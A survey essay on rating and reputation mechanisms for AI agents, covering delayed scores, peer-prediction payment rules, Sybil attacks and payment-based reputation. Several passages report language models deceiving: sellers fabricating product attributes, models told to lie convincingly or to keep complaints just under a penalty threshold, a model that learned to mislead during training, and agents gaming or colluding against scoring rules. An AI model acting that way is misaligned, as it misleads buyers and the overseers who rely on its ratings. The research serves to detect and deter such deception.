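Delayed display is a compromise that hides the score until a target has collected a set number of ratings. In the worked example, if the first 21 raters rate without seeing earlier ratings, their majority is right about 97% of the time. Later raters see the result and mostly follow it, so they add little information, but the verdict they follow is much more reliable than one from the first two raters. The case for delay rests on this kind of calculation, since none of the experiments above tested it. On a forum where most posts get few votes, many posts would never reach the threshold, so hiding scores for a set time may work better.

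Showing items in random order addresses unequal exposure, which hiding the score does not. Music Lab gives some support for using random order. van de Rijt estimated how closely the later downloads would have matched the independent ranking if visitors had ignored the download counts, on a scale where 1 means the same order. When songs appeared in random positions, the actual match averaged 0.78, compared with an estimated 0.79 if visitors had ignored the counts, so the counts barely reduced the match. When songs were ranked by popularity, the actual match averaged 0.66, compared with an estimated 0.75.

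Random order is practical for 48 songs but hardly for 4 million posts, most of which few readers would want to see. An operator could instead reserve a few places in each feed for posts drawn at random. It could also assign raters itself. The organisers of Agents4Science had the same three models review every paper, so a poor first review could not reduce the number of reviews a paper received.

Hiding the author matters too, because raters who can't see a post's score can still be influenced by earlier ratings if they see its author's karma. In *Agents-as-Peers*, showing names raised some models' scores and lowered others', and herding in the randomised-vote experiment depended partly on whether the comment came from a friend or an enemy. Hiding names helps less where writing style identifies the author, and it is hardly possible in trade, because a buyer has to know whom it is paying. But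 when two traders rate each other, the operator can withhold each review until both are in, which also makes retaliation harder.

### What hiding the score costs

Scores exist partly to save others the work of judging, which they can't do if they are hidden. Music Lab's early visitors had 48 unknown songs to choose from and time to try only a few, so many of them missed the best ones. Although the download counts misled some visitors, later visitors used them to decide what to try, and van de Rijt suggests that this is why they found better songs.

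The worked example gives rough numbers for this trade-off. Suppose that 100 agents in turn judge a piece of work and then act on their judgement. If they always see the earlier ratings, about 16 of them are wrong on average. If they never do, 30 are wrong. If the score appears after the first 21 ratings, about 8 are wrong, and most of those are among the 21 who rated without seeing it. With ten agents, an average of 2 are wrong if the ratings are always visible and 3 if they never are, and no delay brings the average much below 2. So delay seems worthwhile for work that many agents will use, but for work that few will look at, it may be better to show whatever ratings exist.

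Much of the conflict disappears if one group of agents gives the ratings and another uses the scores. A conference can hide scores from its reviewers and still publish them to readers. In a market, buyers do both, so a buyer has already seen the seller's score when it rates the purchase.

An operator could get some independent ratings anyway by sending a small random share of buyers to sellers regardless of score and counting those ratings separately. On x402, where the median payment is one cent, these purchases would be cheap, but a buyer that relied on a bad answer could lose far more than a cent. For expensive work, few buyers would take part unless someone compensated them.

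## The view that raters should be paid for informative ratings

Hiding earlier ratings keeps honest raters independent, but it gives no rater a reason to be honest or even to read the work. An agent can save effort by approving everything unread, and its ratings can't be proved wrong if nobody knows the right answer. Economists have therefore looked for rewards that make careful, honest rating earn a rater the most. The reward can be money, or points that bring influence or access.

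The best-known proposal, peer prediction, uses each rater's report to help score the others', so it needs no spot checks. It relies on raters of the same work noticing some of the same things. The aim is an incentive-compatible rule, under which honest reporting is each rater's best choice if the others are honest.

### Paying for an honest forecast

Peer prediction builds on scoring rules, which set a forecaster's payment after the outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 68% chance of rain. If its payment equals the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs, it can earn more by exaggerating. Claiming 100% earns 0.68 on average, while the honest forecast earns 0.68² + 0.32², or about 0.56.

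The logarithmic scoring rule removes this temptation by paying the natural logarithm of that probability:

score = ln(probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome)

A forecast of 100% that comes true scores 0, and the score falls without limit as the probability assigned to the actual outcome approaches zero. If the same forecaster, who believes the probability is 68%, claims 90%, it scores 0.68 × ln 0.90 + 0.32 × ln 0.10 = −0.81 on average. Claiming 50% scores −0.69 on average, and the honest 68% scores −0.63. A forecaster always gets its highest expected score by reporting the probability it believes.

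### A second rater's report as the outcome

Ratings usually have no observable outcome to score against. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, solved this by treating another rater's report as the outcome:

1. A rater reports "good" or "bad".
2. The operator turns that report into a forecast of what a second rater will report.
3. The second rater reports independently, and the operator pays the first rater the logarithmic score of the forecast.

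For example, suppose that work is equally likely to be good or bad and that each rater judges it correctly 80% of the time. Two honest raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A report of "good" therefore becomes a forecast that the second rater will say "good" with probability 0.68 and "bad" with probability 0.32. A rater that thinks the work is good can expect:

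- 0.68 × ln 0.68 + 0.32 × ln 0.32 = −0.63 if it says "good"
- 0.68 × ln 0.32 + 0.32 × ln 0.68 = −0.90 if it says "bad"

A rater earns more by being honest as long as the second rater is honest. The operator can add 1.14 to every payment so that none is negative, and the advantage of being honest stays the same.

Paying raters for agreeing would be simpler. It would work in the example above, but it fails when one rating is much more common than the other. In a 2004 draft, Miller and colleagues consider products that are equally likely to be good or bad. A good product makes a good impression on 85% of raters, and a bad one on 45%. Even a rater with a bad impression then expects a 54% chance that the next rater has a good one, so it will say "good" if it is paid only for agreeing. Under the logarithmic rule, it earns about −0.69 for honesty and −0.75 for saying "good", because the false report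 produces an overconfident forecast. On sites like eBay and Moltbook, paying for agreement would penalise the few critics.

The operator can also motivate effort by scaling up the payments. In the 80% example, a rater that says "good" without reading the work earns −0.76 on average, 0.14 less than one that reads it and reports honestly. If the operator multiplies all payments by a large enough number, this difference will cover the cost of reading.

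The same method can outweigh a conflict of interest, but it may be expensive. A false report costs the rater 0.27, so if an agent would gain $1 by marking down a rival, the operator must multiply payments by about 3.7 to offset that gain. The best and worst payments would then be $2.80 apart. When a rating helps decide who wins a large contract, the payments would have to be large too.

The method also requires the operator to know how often work is good and how accurate raters are. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating both from past ratings. A rater that knows something the operator doesn't may still distort its report to correct the forecast, so Miller and colleagues would let raters report such beliefs separately.

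### When everyone says "good"

Raters can earn more by all ignoring the work than by all rating it honestly. Suppose every rater says "good" about everything. Each report becomes a forecast that the second rater will say "good" with probability 0.68. The second rater always does, so each rater earns ln 0.68 = −0.39, which is more than the −0.63 for honesty. A rater that said "bad" instead would earn only ln 0.32 = −1.14.

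Uninformative equilibria exist because the operator compares reports only with one another, never with the truth. Designers can't eliminate these equilibria in general, but they can set payments so that raters earn less in them than by reporting honestly.

### Subtracting agreement between different tasks

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) pays raters for informative ratings by comparing their ratings across several tasks. Suppose raters A and B both rate post 1, A also rates post 2, and B also rates post 3. A receives 1 if the two agree about post 1, and loses 1 if its rating of post 2 matches B's rating of post 3. The second comparison involves two unrelated posts, so it measures only how often the raters would agree by habit or chance.

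In the example with even odds and 80% accuracy, honest raters agree 68% of the time on the same post and 50% of the time on different posts, so each earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. If everyone always says "good", they agree 100% of the time in both comparisons and earn 0, and a rater who tosses a coin also earns 0 on average.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium pays more than the one in which all raters make a full effort and report honestly, even if some raters are more accurate than others. (If every rater swapped "good" and "bad", they would earn the same 0.18, so they would gain nothing by swapping.) They also prove that honesty is essentially the only equilibrium if each task has some chance, however small, of including a trusted rater that is right more than half the time, even if the operator doesn't know which rater that is.

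The proofs assume that raters can't identify their partners and so can't collude with them. They also assume that raters can coordinate only on the quality of the work.

### Cheap features that all raters can see

Without that last assumption, the rule can reward raters for agreeing on something unrelated to quality. Suppose half of all posts are long, length has nothing to do with quality, and every rater says "good" to long posts and "bad" to short ones. The raters always agree on the same post and agree half the time on different posts, so each earns 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. This is almost three times the payment for honesty, and it takes almost no work. A lone honest rater among them would earn 0, because its ratings would match theirs only by chance.

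Raters earn more by joining the scheme than by rating honestly once more than about 26% of raters have joined. If a share x of raters report length and the rest report quality, a rater that reports length earns 0.50x on average and an honest one earns 0.18(1 − x).

*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) mentions earlier work on such "cheap signals", with the example of participants who agree to answer with the first letter of each question. People would usually have to arrange this, but agents built on one model might not, since the same training gives them the same habits. If a model favours long answers or confident wording, all its copies will tend to favour the same posts, even though each may be reporting exactly what it thinks.

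In the worked example, two copies that always form the same impression also earn 0.50, although that impression is still right only 80% of the time. They earn more than two independent raters of equal accuracy, even though the second copy adds no information. If the payments also serve as a training reward, training would presumably strengthen whatever the copies have in common, whether or not it relates to quality.

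Operators can partly remedy this by comparing each rater with one built on a different model, which helps with habits that differ between models. They can also choose posts of equal length for the second comparison. Raters that report length would then agree 100% of the time in both comparisons and earn 0, but this works only for features the operator has thought of. For a related problem, Miller and colleagues suggest asking for a separate rating of each aspect that might help a rater predict the others' reports.

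### Two other payment rules

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a rule that works with a single question. Each rater gives its own answer and predicts how the others will answer. The highest scores go to answers that are more common than the raters collectively predicted. If 40% of reviewers call a proof flawed and the average prediction was 25%, "flawed" scores well even though most reviewers disagree. A reviewer that has found a flaw will usually think it more likely that others have found it too. It will therefore expect the group as a whole to underestimate how common the answer "flawed" is, and so expect to score well by answering honestly.

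The rule therefore protects minority views, but Prelec's guarantee requires an unlimited number of raters. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that a later version for small groups, unlike the original, paid raters the most when they all gave the same answer.

Kong's own rule needs only two raters, and each has to rate only four items if the choice is between "good" and "bad". The operator splits the items into two batches, counts each combination of ratings within a batch, and calculates:

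D = (both say "good" × both say "bad") − (only A says "good" × only B says "good")

Each rater's payment is D for one batch times D for the other, where D is the determinant of the two-by-two table of counts. D is always 0 if either rater gives every item the same rating. If a rater flips a random 10% of its ratings, its expected payment falls by 36%, whatever the other rater does. Kong calls a rule with this kind of guarantee dominantly truthful. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021), Kong's follow-up, defines a rule as dominantly truthful if honesty maximises a rater's expected payment whatever the others do, and earns strictly more than uninformative reporting if the others are honest.

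This guarantee is stronger than Dasgupta and Ghosh's, but it holds only on average, and the payments are very noisy. With four items and 80% accuracy, two honest raters would each receive 1 about 6% of the time, lose 1 about 2% of the time, and otherwise receive nothing. More items reduce the noise, and *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) studies how quickly. More familiar measures of shared information would not avoid the problem. Shannon's mutual information is the best known, and *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains that no fixed number of items is enough to estimate it without bias.

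Kong's guarantee also doesn't cover features that are easy to observe, such as length, because it assumes that a rater's only information is its impression of the work. Under this rule, raters that all report length would earn nearly eight times as much as honest ones. The guarantee also applies only to impressions that raters already have. Kong points out that no such rule can motivate a rater to make an effort if no other rater does.

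### How people responded

These results show which reports would be profitable, but they don't show what raters will do. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran what they describe as the first controlled online experiment on a peer-prediction rule, with 1,988 participants. Each player received a candy from one of two houses, which gave out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions, and then made a claim to a clown about which kind it was. The clown paid each player according to the group's claims. The instructions made clear that false claims were allowed. Players could see earlier claims but not talk to one another.

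The researchers tried four payment rules. All of them made honesty an equilibrium, but they differed in how much they paid players for making the same claim.

| Payment rule | Games that ended in coordinated claims | Games that ended in honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Identical claims pay more than honesty, and M&M's pay best | About 46% (all M&M's) | About 5% |
| Identical claims pay more than honesty, equally for either candy | 36% (all gummy bears) | Under 4% |
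| Identical claims are not an equilibrium | Under 5% | 0% |
| Identical claims pay far less than honesty | Under 2% | 0% |

The last two rules largely stopped players from coordinating but did not make them honest. Many seemed to choose at random, perhaps because the payment tables were hard to understand. In a fifth version, players received $0.90 per round whatever they claimed, and two-thirds of them were honest in every round. Under three of the four peer-prediction rules, only 15% to 20% of players were.

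The experiment's setup favours flat pay, because players learned the type of candy without effort. A flat payment gives raters no reason to read a long paper carefully, and Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may suit tasks where honest work takes much more effort than scheming. They also didn't test Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Still, the result is a warning for operators whose agents already rate honestly, because a payment scheme may lead those agents to look for the most profitable report instead of telling the truth.

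### Peer prediction between language models

Reviews and answers are usually text, not a choice between "good" and "bad". Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, developed a version for free text. Several models, called participants, answer the same question, and each round of scoring involves three roles:

- The source is the participant whose answer is up for scoring.
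- The target is another participant, and its answer serves as the outcome.
- The expert is a separate model that predicts the target's answer, once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it.

The source's score is the improvement in the expert's prediction:

score = log P(target's answer given source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 2% without the source's answer and 10% after reading it. The source earns ln(0.10/0.02) = 1.61. If the source's answer had misled the expert and lowered the probability to 1%, the source would have earned −0.69. Participants take turns as source and target, and each participant's final score is its average score as source.

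The researchers first show the expert three other questions with both participants' answers, so that it can learn how the two sets of answers relate. They then record the probability that the expert assigns to the target's actual text.

If all participants gave the same empty reply, the expert could predict it equally well with or without the source, so everyone would score 0. A source that knows more than the target can still help the expert predict the target's reply, but a source that knows less can't. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

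### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior, meaning the same beliefs about which answers participants are likely to hold and how those answers are related. Under this assumption, honest answers and predictions form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payoff. This holds because a participant's expected score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's, which distorting an answer can't increase.

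Models with different training will hardly have identical beliefs, so the second theorem drops this assumption. It lets each agent's prior be an independent draw from a common population of priors, and limits how much the priors can vary. One constant, I₀, caps how strongly one participant's answer can bear on another's. The other, L₀, caps how far two agents can disagree about the probability of an answer. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating, with probability 1 − δ, if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

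(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + A/δ),

where A is the number of possible answers. The theorem also requires a small change to the method, which averages the experts' probabilities before taking the logarithm.

The formula can require many participants and experts. With I₀ = L₀ = 1, four possible answers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it requires about 1,470 of each. The main experiments used a handful of participants, often with one expert, so the theoretical guarantee does not support their results.

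Both theorems apply to one agent deviating at a time, and Qiu and colleagues say that the theorems don't cover collusion. Honesty here means reporting one's own belief, so if all participants share a misconception, reporting it is honest and earns a high reward.

### Training a model with a much weaker expert

For the training experiment, the researchers used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), as participants and told one of them to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has about one-sixtieth as many parameters. The questions came from a set of 37,079 on subjects from mathematics to law. The researchers used the questions' known answers only to measure accuracy.

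The researchers first reduced a Llama model's accuracy by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score, which restored most of the lost accuracy. Accuracy recovered less when they chose the preferred answers by asking a model to judge quality directly, even with a judge of 7 billion parameters.

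This shows that peer-prediction scores can carry a useful training signal when no strong judge is available. It tests only to a limited extent whether a model can learn to exploit the scores, because the researchers collected the scored answers in advance. A model that kept generating new answers and receiving new scores would have more chances to find a shared feature that takes little effort to produce.

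### Weak experts against model judges

In another set of experiments, the researchers compared peer prediction and direct judging as ways of detecting deception. The participants in each run were copies of one model, with some told to answer honestly and others to deceive convincingly. When the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, direct judging did worse than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size, and it worked better as the size gap grew.

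Qiu and colleagues explain this with the example of a juror. A juror who can work out the case alone hardly needs an informant. One who can't must rely on the informant's testimony, which helps a lot if it is honest and does a lot of harm if it is false, so the difference is easier to detect.

The advantage disappears with more capable experts. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and the correctness of individual answers (1 is perfect), for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

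| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | **0.10** | 0.04 |
| 360 million | **0.10** | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | **0.19** | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | **0.12** |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | **0.19** |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | **0.24** |

Qiu and colleagues point out that such correlations are bound to be low, since each answer is either right or wrong. That doesn't explain why peer prediction has a negative correlation with the two largest experts, where correct answers tended to receive lower scores than incorrect ones. An operator with a judge about as capable as the participants would do better to ask the judge directly.

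Results also depended on the subject. When the researchers averaged scores by subject, the correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method may therefore be poorly suited to rating essays or forum posts. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing several on a small set of tasks with known answers, so in practice the method still needs some ground truth.

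### When many participants deceive

Qiu and colleagues tested whether peer prediction only measures similarity to the majority, which would favor honest participants whenever most participants are honest and give similar answers. They mixed participants from different model families and, separately, used equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones. The scores still detected deception, and did so better with weaker experts. The same was true for a model that had learned to mislead during ordinary training on human feedback, without any instruction to deceive.

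Their appendix also varies the number of deceivers among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest participants scored higher than deceivers when only one of the four deceived, but lower when two or three did. In the latter cases, an operator that hired or promoted agents by score would have favoured the deceptive ones.

A 360-million-parameter expert did better. Honest participants generally outscored deceivers, though results varied between subjects when three of the four deceived. The researchers also compared each participant's score with what it would have earned by switching strategy while the others kept theirs. By this measure, honesty earned higher scores overall, however many of the others deceived.

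The deceivers in these runs were not coordinating, although Qiu and colleagues present the runs as first results on collusion. Each was told to give a false and convincing answer, but they had no plan for making their answers match. Colluders that agreed on a false answer, or on a hidden pattern in their wording, would make one another's answers easier to predict and could probably score higher.

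### Penalising the seller

In a market, an operator can also penalize dishonesty by the agent being rated. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a market in which language models wrote product listings and competed for buyers. Sellers often invented attributes such as "organic". Even when told to be honest, they fabricated 63% to 80% of the attributes they added under competitive pressure. The operator sees only complaints, which are unreliable because some deceived buyers never complain and some satisfied ones complain by mistake.

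Their penalty rule, CARP, lowers a seller's reputation r, a number between 0 and 1, by

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

D is the share of buyers who complain, and τ is the share that the operator forgives. The constant c sets the overall severity of the penalty, and λ sets how much harsher it is for sellers with good reputations. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so each complaint about a trusted seller should count for more. With their values, τ = 0.075 and λ = 3.6, a seller with a 5% complaint rate receives no penalty. At 17.5%, the penalty is 0.10c for a seller with the worst reputation and 0.46c for one with the best.

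The forgiveness band protected honest sellers, who kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 89% under CARP without the band and 96% when the operator used the Beta score. CARP also gave the best overall result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models tested.

However, the penalty alone barely changed how much sellers lied. It protected buyers mainly by reducing the liars' sales. Lying fell only when the researchers also added a note to the seller's prompt after each drop in reputation, instructing the seller to reconsider whatever might have caused the drop. When the note stayed in the prompt for later rounds, the fabrication rate fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that lied most and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A neutral note with the same timing had almost no effect. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may connect a drop in reputation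 to their own lying without a note. If they don't, the operator of an open market can't rely on this remedy, because it doesn't control the prompts of other people's agents.

Sellers can also try to keep complaints against them just below the level that is forgiven. Yang and colleagues calculate that a seller who did this perfectly could do only limited harm, unless real complaints became almost indistinguishable from mistaken ones. When they told models to try it, the models misjudged the limit, lied too much and lost their reputations, but they misled far more buyers than the perfect seller would have.

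CARP relies on buyers to complain in good faith, and the study leaves colluding sellers to later work. Suppose an honest seller has 100 buyers and 5 of them complain by mistake. A rival that made three purchases and complained about each would raise the complaint rate to 8 in 103, or 7.8%, which is enough to trigger a penalty. The penalty would also be harshest for sellers with the best reputations, whom a rival has most reason to attack.

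## The view that ratings should count only from identities that are costly to fake

The designs described so far treat each account as a separate rater. Suppose 101 agents judge a paper without seeing one another's ratings, and one party then opens 102 accounts that all report "good". That party decides the majority. Hiding earlier ratings doesn't help, because the owner doesn't need to see the score to choose what the accounts report. Paying for informative ratings could make the problem worse, because the owner can easily have every account rate by a feature such as length and earn more than honest raters.

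Supporters of this view, many of them from computer security, conclude that no scoring rule helps if one party can pose as a thousand raters. They would make identities costly to create, or compute scores so that extra identities add no influence.

### Why fake accounts are hard to rule out

John Douceur described this problem in a 2002 paper, *The Sybil Attack*. An agent on a network sees only messages, so one program sending them under a thousand names looks much like a thousand programs.

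An operator could ask each account to prove that it has its own computer, for example by solving a puzzle that takes an ordinary machine an hour. But a party with fifty machines can pass this test fifty times, and if accounts take the test at different times, one machine can pass it for all of them. According to Prost, Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination.

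### What cheap names cost honest newcomers

Free accounts also make whitewashing easy. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyzed how this harms everyone else. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but a new name is free. After each round, new players replace a share α of the existing ones.

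If names were permanent, players could punish anyone who had just defected, and nearly everyone would cooperate. But if names can be changed freely, a player can defect, gain an extra payoff of 1, and return looking like a newcomer. The remedy is to make being a newcomer unpleasant by having newcomers cooperate with established players, who defect against them with probability q.

In a large population, a newcomer then earns (2 − α)q less in its first round than an established player does. A player that defects and changes its name has a probability of 1 − α of still being there to pay this price. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if

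(1 − α)(2 − α)q ≥ 1.

If players stay for ten rounds on average (α = 0.1), q must be at least 0.585, so established players exploit newcomers in more than half of their meetings, although most newcomers have done nothing wrong. The population loses α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would yield, or about 5%.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes. For example, players could trust all newcomers and stop cooperating altogether as soon as anyone defects. That would deter whitewashing, but one mistake would permanently end cooperation.

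A 5% loss may be tolerable. But it rises to 14% if players stay for only four rounds on average, and an AI agent that its owner starts for one job and then shuts down may stay for even fewer.

### Weighting each rating by the rater's own reputation

New accounts would have little influence if each rating counted in proportion to the rater's own reputation. This is circular, because the rater's reputation also depends on ratings. EigenTrust (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) handles this by repeating the calculation until the scores stop changing.

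Suppose there are three agents, and each divides its trust according to its past experience:

- A gives half of its trust to B and half to C.
- B gives all of its trust to C.
- C gives all of its trust to A.

Each agent starts with a score of one third and passes it on in these proportions. After one step, A has 0.33, B has 0.17 and C has 0.50. After many steps, the scores settle at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. B has the lowest score because its only support is half of A's trust.

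Suppose one party opens accounts D and E, which give all their trust to each other. D does one good job for A, and A moves a tenth of its trust to D, leaving 0.45 each for B and C. At every step, a tenth of A's score flows to D, and none of it comes back. Eventually D and E hold all the trust in the system.

EigenTrust limits this with a set of agents that the operator trusts from the start. If A is the only such agent and 20% of all trust returns to it at every step, the scores settle at 0.415 for A, 0.150 for B, 0.269 for C, and 0.166 for D and E combined. A ring of ten thousand accounts instead of two would hold the same total, because the total depends on how much trust honest agents send into the ring.

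The ring still raises D's score. With E's help, D scores 0.092, compared with 0.038 if it had worked alone and given its trust to A. EigenTrust therefore limits the gain from fake accounts but does not eliminate it.

### Why a neutral score can't be Sybil-proof

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones such as giving every agent the same score. Traupman describes a symmetric function as one whose scores stay the same when the agents are relabelled. Such a function uses only the pattern of ratings and gives no particular agent a special role. Net votes, the mean and the Beta score are all symmetric, and so is EigenTrust without its pre-trusted agents.

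An attacker can defeat a symmetric function by copying the whole network. Suppose there are 50 agents, and the attacker ranks near the bottom. It opens 50 accounts and has them rate one another exactly as the real agents do, so one of them holds the same position in the copy as the top agent holds in the original. A symmetric function scores accounts only by their position in the network, so it must give these two the same score, and the attacker's account ties for first place.

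In the lecture slides *Network Economics*, Loiseau (2016) states that no symmetric function can stop every agent from improving its rank, even if each can add only one fake account.

The way out is to give up symmetry and compute scores from the viewpoint of one particular agent. One method is maximum flow, which treats trust like water in pipes. Each link has a capacity, and a target's score is the most that can flow to it from the agent asking. Suppose agent P wants to rate two strangers, S and M:

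- P trusts Q up to 5 and R up to 3.
- Q trusts S up to 4, and R trusts S up to 3.
- R trusts M up to 2.

S scores 7, with 4 arriving through Q and 3 through R. M scores 2. M then opens a thousand accounts, each of which trusts M up to 100. Its score is still 2, because trust from P can reach M only through the link from R, which carries at most 2. For the same reason, none of the fake accounts can score more than 2. M can raise its score only by earning more trust from honest agents.

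Loiseau points out that under maximum flow, an agent can't raise its score by splitting into several accounts, but it can raise its rank. Suppose Q also trusts a third stranger, T, up to 1, and M trusts T up to 2. T scores 3 and ranks above M. If M splits into two unconnected accounts, one that receives R's trust and one that trusts T, T's score falls to 1 while M's stays at 2, so M moves ahead. PathRank, a related method that relies on a single best path to each target, prevents both.

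Personal scores provide no public ranking that everyone can consult, and an agent can't rate another agent that none of its contacts can reach. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a broader trade-off in reputation systems between working for many purposes, needing no trusted party and resisting Sybil attacks.

### Fake feedback on the ERC-8004 registry

On the ERC-8004 registry, accounts are almost free, and the contract's only rule against fake feedback is that an agent's registered owner or operator can't rate it. An owner can evade this rule by rating the agent from a new wallet.

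In a June 2026 study, Xiong and colleagues looked for such wallets by tracing where their first funds came from. A new wallet needs a little cryptocurrency to pay transaction fees, and someone has to send it. When the first payments to several raters led back to the same wallet, directly or through other wallets, they flagged those raters as a likely Sybil group. The study covers three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

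| Blockchain | Raters flagged | Feedback flagged | Rated agents | Agents with no other feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 41.4% | 1,559 | 247 (15.8%) |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 96.3% | 4,310 | 3,356 (77.9%) |
| Base | 90.6% | 92.6% | 28,592 | 24,822 (86.8%) |

Removing the flagged feedback would leave about 82% of the rated agents with no rating at all.

A common source of funds doesn't prove that raters have the same owner. Unrelated agents may have received their first funds from the same exchange or platform, so the true proportion of fakes could be lower. But the raters' behaviour also looked automated. The largest groups moved from agent to agent, leaving the same scores and labels, and one rater on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

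Among agents that also had unflagged feedback, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues think the pattern fits automated seeding of reputations better than independent reviews.

Changing how ratings are combined would fix only part of the problem. The registry's built-in summary is a plain mean, and it accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, but a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that mean to zero. A cap on values would prevent this. A median would be even harder to manipulate, since an attacker needs about half of the ratings to control it. But rated agents on Base had only 4.3 ratings on average, so five new accounts would usually form a majority. At the median fee of $0.0027 per rating, their ratings would cost about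 1.4 cents.

At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a verifiable transaction and capping the influence of all accounts that share a funder.

### Anduin: reputation from payments

Anduin uses payments in place of ratings. Ramji and colleagues built it on the records of 66 million x402 payments. A payment is not automatically good evidence, because an attacker can pay itself from its own accounts and lose only the fees. Anduin therefore counts only payments that connect a new provider to one that the buyer already uses. The connection always has the same form:

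buyer → provider it already pays → another buyer that pays that provider → new provider

A fake buyer can pay the new provider any amount if both have the same owner. But to join such a chain, it must also pay a provider that the real buyer already uses, and it doesn't get that money back.

The three algorithms differ in how they combine these chains. Suppose a buyer has paid provider P $4. Buyer X has paid $8 each to P and a new provider, N, and buyer Y has paid $1 each to P and N.

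- **Plain flow** is the maximum-flow method. All trust must pass through the buyer's $4 link to P, so N scores 4.
- **Summed flow** gives X and Y separate copies of that $4 link. X contributes 4 and Y contributes 1, so N scores 5.
- **Amplified flow** pools the copies into one link of $8, which X can use in full. N scores 8.

Ramji and colleagues prove that under all three algorithms, an attacker paying m dollars to honest providers can't raise its score above m, however many accounts it opens.

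To test the algorithms, the researchers used 90 days of payments to predict which new provider each buyer would pay next. They could check the predictions for 813 of the 136,646 buyers, the only ones that paid an established provider for the first time in the following 30 days. They then calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to put its own provider first, or among the top 25, on all 813 buyers' lists, which had 381 candidates on average.

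| Ranking rule | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of buyers that share a provider with this buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Plain flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Amplified flow predicted purchases about as well as counting buyers with a provider in common, but cost 23 times as much to manipulate. Plain flow predicted poorly because many providers tied at the maximum score for 78% of buyers.

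The $8,259 is 20% of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers had spent in total, but this percentage overstates Anduin's safety for many buyers. A place in the top 25 costs only 1.3% of their spending. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could reach the top of its list for $291, or 2.3% of that amount. A fraudulent seller that expected to take more than $291 from this buyer would still profit. The attacker receives whatever services it buys from the honest providers, so its real loss may be smaller.

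The proof also assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already pays. An attacker could run a cheap and useful service until many buyers used it, then have its fake accounts pay that service. The money would return to the attacker, and the fake accounts could promote a fraudulent provider for little more than the fees.

The prediction test measures what buyers chose, not quality. A payment record also contains no complaints, so a buyer that paid once and got nothing useful still counts in the provider's favour.

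### AgentRank-UC and a clique of fake agents

*Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes AgentRank-UC, a ranking that uses reports of quality. It runs a recursion like EigenTrust's twice, once on how often agents call one another (usage) and once on how well those calls turned out (competence). It then multiplies the two results, so an agent needs both to rank highly.

They tested it in a simulated market where a clique of 5 to 10 mediocre agents called one another as often as possible. The table shows the clique's share of the total score across three types of task.

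| Ranking | Clique's share |
|---|---|
| Usage only | 14–17% |
| AgentRank-UC | 11–12% |
| Competence only | 8–9% |

AgentRank-UC reduced the clique's share, but ignoring usage worked better. The test was also an easy one for the competence half of the score, because the fake agents inflated their call counts but reported outcomes truthfully. In the proposed system, callers report their own results, so a real clique would presumably claim that every call had gone perfectly. The agent receiving the calls can confirm how many there were, but this doesn't help if it belongs to the clique. The proposal also includes random audits of 1% to 5% of caller–provider pairs, which may be the more important defence.

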